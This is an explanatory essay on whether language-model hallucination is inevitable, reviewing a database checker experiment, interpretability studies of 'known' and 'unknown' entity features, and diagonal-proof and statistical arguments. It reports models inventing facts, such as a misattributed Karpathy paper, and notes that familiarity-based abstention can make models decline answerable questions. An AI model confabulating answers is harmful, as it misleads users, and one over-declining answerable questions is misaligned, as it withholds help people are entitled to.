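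A model that must produce a next token can still avoid saying anything false, because it can produce the first token of "I don't know." The argument therefore depends on the premise that nothing inside a transformer separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Ackermann and Emanuilov say that a low probability reflects a lack of precedent in the text, not an awareness of ignorance. That may be true, but for an arbitrary fact, a lack of precedent is a very good reason to decline to answer. Even without awareness of its ignorance, a model needs only some internal quantity that tends to differ between the questions it would get right and those it would get wrong.

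OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, presumably a transformer like nearly all current models, seems to have some way to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. It was right far more often on the SimpleQA questions it chose to answer than on those it answered only when told to guess.

### A checker that already has the answers

Ackermann and Emanuilov's main evidence is an experiment from their earlier paper, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). They built a knowledge graph of 118,047 facts about American rivers, mostly from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. In their neurosymbolic system, a language model drafts an answer using facts retrieved from the graph. Software then breaks the draft into simple claims, such as that one river is a tributary of another, and looks each one up. If a claim is missing from the graph or violates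 a rule, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth, the system replies "I don't know".

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned on the river facts | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned to abstain | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with retrieved passages | 89.5% |
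| Model with the checker | 89.1% |

All of the checker's abstentions were appropriate (100 percent "abstention precision"), and it let through no false answers to questions outside the graph. It did equally well on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another.

These perfect scores were close to guaranteed. Ackermann and Emanuilov count an abstention as appropriate when the graph does not support the claim, which is also when the system abstains. If the model correctly names a tributary that the graph omits, the checker blocks a true answer, and this counts as a success. If the graph gives the wrong length for a river, the checker lets the error through. A language model had filled in about 15 percent of the graph's attributes, which Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge may make the test circular. They also assumed that the software extracted every claim perfectly and ran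 each condition only once.

The experiment shows that a database can keep a model from asserting things the database doesn't contain. That is useful where a good database exists, but the facts came from outside the model, and ordinary retrieval raised accuracy just as much.

The evidence that training cannot achieve the same thing is much weaker. It comes from one small model whose accuracy fell by half after it was fine-tuned on the same facts it was tested on, which suggests that the fine-tuning went badly. The version trained to abstain had an abstention precision of 56.7 percent, which Ackermann and Emanuilov call barely better than chance. But this model answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, so even random abstentions would usually have prevented a wrong answer, and it is unclear what they mean by chance. The training also used no rewards, only imitation of answers in which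 "I don't know" replaced the model's mistakes, so the experiment cannot show that better rewards would fail.

### How a model recognises a name

Researchers have looked for the internal signals that the structural argument rules out. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that models could easily learn to predict whether they knew the answer to a question, at least for questions of a given kind. Larger models were better at judging their own answers, and models judged an answer more accurately after seeing many of their other attempts at the same question.

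Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, learned more about what such a signal might consist of. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns, called features, have a recognisable meaning.

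Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one responded to *12 Angry Men* and another to the non-existent "20 Angry Men". The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name, most clearly in the middle layers. The features for unknown names were also more active for songs released after the models' training.

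Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect answers by using them as steering vectors while the model processed a question. Adding the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature made the same model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1.

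*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the steering with 400 questions about unknown names. Abstentions rose from 132 to 316, so the effect is real. But the original scoring method, which looked for set phrases, would have counted 369 abstentions, so the first results probably overstated its size.

Steering can show that a feature can change an answer without showing that the model normally uses that feature. The added signal was about twice as large as the numbers it was added to, and a signal that strong might have effects that never occur in normal use. Removing a feature is a better test. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" feature, it declined to answer far less often.

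The base model had these features before any post-training. Apparently, pretraining taught the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training then connected this distinction to declining to answer. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing inside a transformer corresponds to ignorance. It also helps explain how post-training can reduce false answers without adding facts.

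### A familiar name with an unknown answer

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline questions by default. Any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it responds that it can't find a record of him. Yet when it continues a document that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it supplies "pickleball".

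When researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, seemingly at random. Suppressing those features during the question about Jordan sometimes made the model sound unsure. The interventions had to be very strong to have these effects, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. The circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

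This mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer.

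Familiarity is therefore an imperfect substitute for knowledge. It doesn't help a model choose between Einstein and Witten, because the model recognises both names. Relying on it can also make a model too cautious. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that declines whenever a name seems unfamiliar will decline more questions about rare subjects, and it will presumably know some of those answers.

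Other internal signals come closer to indicating whether an answer is wrong, but they are also unreliable. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that tended to be more active before wrong answers. It also responded to ordinary text about unknowns, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature's activity could be used to identify the wrong one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

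*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports better results on a narrower task, judging whether supplied documents support an answer. It trained simple classifiers on the internal numbers of a model that had read the answer but not written it. The classifiers ranked a supported answer above an unsupported one 88 to 89 percent of the time, which was better than asking the model directly. But a supported answer can still be false if the document is wrong, and the training and test labels were produced by the same annotation rules.

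A signal that works on one kind of question may not work on another. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier research in which signals of truthfulness generalised poorly from one dataset to another. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers features to make a model abstain more often, reports that the method carried over well to mathematical reasoning but less well to questions where the model has to find and combine several pieces of evidence to tell whether it should decline.

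A model may also have a useful signal and not act on it. According to the forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, Llama 3.1 represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will decline to answer. If so, post-training could improve the connection between the two, as Kalai and colleagues hope. The connection can also get worse, since *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* found that steering could suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

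The evidence is consistent with a weaker version of the structural argument. A transformer can contain signals of what it knows, but nothing in its design guarantees that those signals are accurate or that its answers will reflect them. A database lookup does provide a guarantee, but only for what is in the database, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the entries.

### A truth that contradicts every model

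Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue from the theory of computation instead. In their proof, a language model is any program that takes a text and always finishes with an answer, however it works inside.

"Hallucination is Inevitable" considers a hypothetical world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model counts as hallucinating in this world if, however long it trains, it still answers at least one of infinitely many questions incorrectly. Saying "I don't know" also counts as a mistake, unless that is the correct answer.

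The proof uses a diagonal construction, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of models, in which each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then chooses the correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong. The correct answer to question 1 is anything other than what model 1 says, the correct answer to question 2 is anything other than what model 2 says, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the result might look like this:

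| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Correct answer | No | Yes | No |

Each model is wrong about the question in bold. More training doesn't help, because the list already includes every later stage of training. The construction works for any collection of models that a program can list. One such collection contains every model whose running time stays below some fixed power of the length of its input, and Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in that group.

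A small change to the argument makes each model wrong infinitely many times. If the correct answer to question 10 differs from the answers of models 1 to 10, the correct answer to question 11 differs from those of models 1 to 11, and so on, then model 10 is wrong about question 10 and every question after it. This requires questions with many possible answers, which is possible because there is no limit to the number of texts that could serve as an answer.

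The proof starts with any model and then defines a set of correct answers that the model gets wrong. This doesn't show that the model is wrong about the real world. By the same standard, even a pocket calculator hallucinates, because we can invent a world in which 2 + 2 is 5.

Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and list real problems that are too hard for certain programs. One is to list every string of *n* letters that can be made from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so when *n* is 100 the list would have about 10³⁰ entries, and no computer could finish it. Another is to decide whether one statement in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, follows from another. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case.

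These limits are real, but they don't force a model to say anything false. A model can truthfully say that the list is too long to write. A program that searches for proofs can report those it finds and otherwise say that it has not found one. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) describes a trick request for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of writing. Any sentence the model writes fails the test, and the paper counts a refusal as a failure too, but a model that points out the contradiction has said something true.

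The proof by Xu and colleagues applies to every kind of program, including any design that might replace the transformer. It therefore doesn't support Ackermann and Emanuilov, who cite it as evidence that the transformer causes hallucination. Xu and colleagues exempt systems that draw on outside sources, such as databases, because their theorem covers only what a model learns from examples of questions and answers.

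### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from the diagonal argument that any model, however large or well trained, will hallucinate on some questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that these errors exist but ask how often anyone would encounter them.

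Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user asks one of them is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues measure hallucination by the probability

Pr(*h*(*S*) ∉ *F*(*S*)),

where *S* is a question drawn at random from those that users ask, *h*(*S*) is the model's answer, and *F*(*S*) is the set of acceptable answers. They allow several acceptable answers to a question, including statements about what no one can settle. Asked whether the continuum hypothesis is true, for instance, a model may say that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove it.

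They prove that some training method makes this probability as small as one likes, given enough correct examples. This holds whatever the truth is and whichever questions users tend to ask, so it also holds in a world built by the diagonal construction to make every model fail.

The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question it has seen with its answer and returns an empty text for any other question. This works because very long questions are rare. Once the program has stored nearly all the short questions that people ask, it will seldom receive a new one.

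This takes an impractical amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible texts of just 20 characters, and the number of examples the proof requires grows with the number of possible texts. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assuming something about language or the world. Real models do better because questions and answers have patterns, which the proof leaves out by design.

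The theorem therefore shows that the diagonal argument sets no minimum on how often hallucinations happen, but not that developers can get them close to zero in practice. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm. That conclusion is correct but broad, because "algorithm" includes the architecture, the rewards and the time available for computation. Whether a rare error is negligible also depends on its consequences.

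### When a system may decline

Kalai and colleagues more directly reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a program that looks up answers, does sums and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never gives a false answer, even though it can answer sums that nobody has asked before.

By Xu and colleagues' definition, this program hallucinates almost constantly, because "I don't know" is rarely the one correct answer. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether declining to answer is a failure than about what programs can do. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. For the calculator, that would have to be a world with different arithmetic.

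If hallucination means a plausible false statement, no theorem shows that it is unavoidable for a system that is allowed to decline questions. Such a system still can't answer every question correctly. To avoid false statements, it has to decline some questions that no program can settle, some that it could settle only with more time than it has, and questions about arbitrary facts that none of its sources contain. False statements are much harder to avoid for a base model, because pretraining favours calibration.

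Limits on what can be computed explain few of the errors that users meet. Looking up when a politician took office or checking whether a paper exists is trivial for a computer. A chatbot that invents the date or the paper lacked the fact or failed to recall it, and its imperfect signals of ignorance did not stop it from answering.

The transformer's design contributes to some errors, such as miscounting letters and failing to combine two remembered facts, but a model can often avoid both by writing out the steps.
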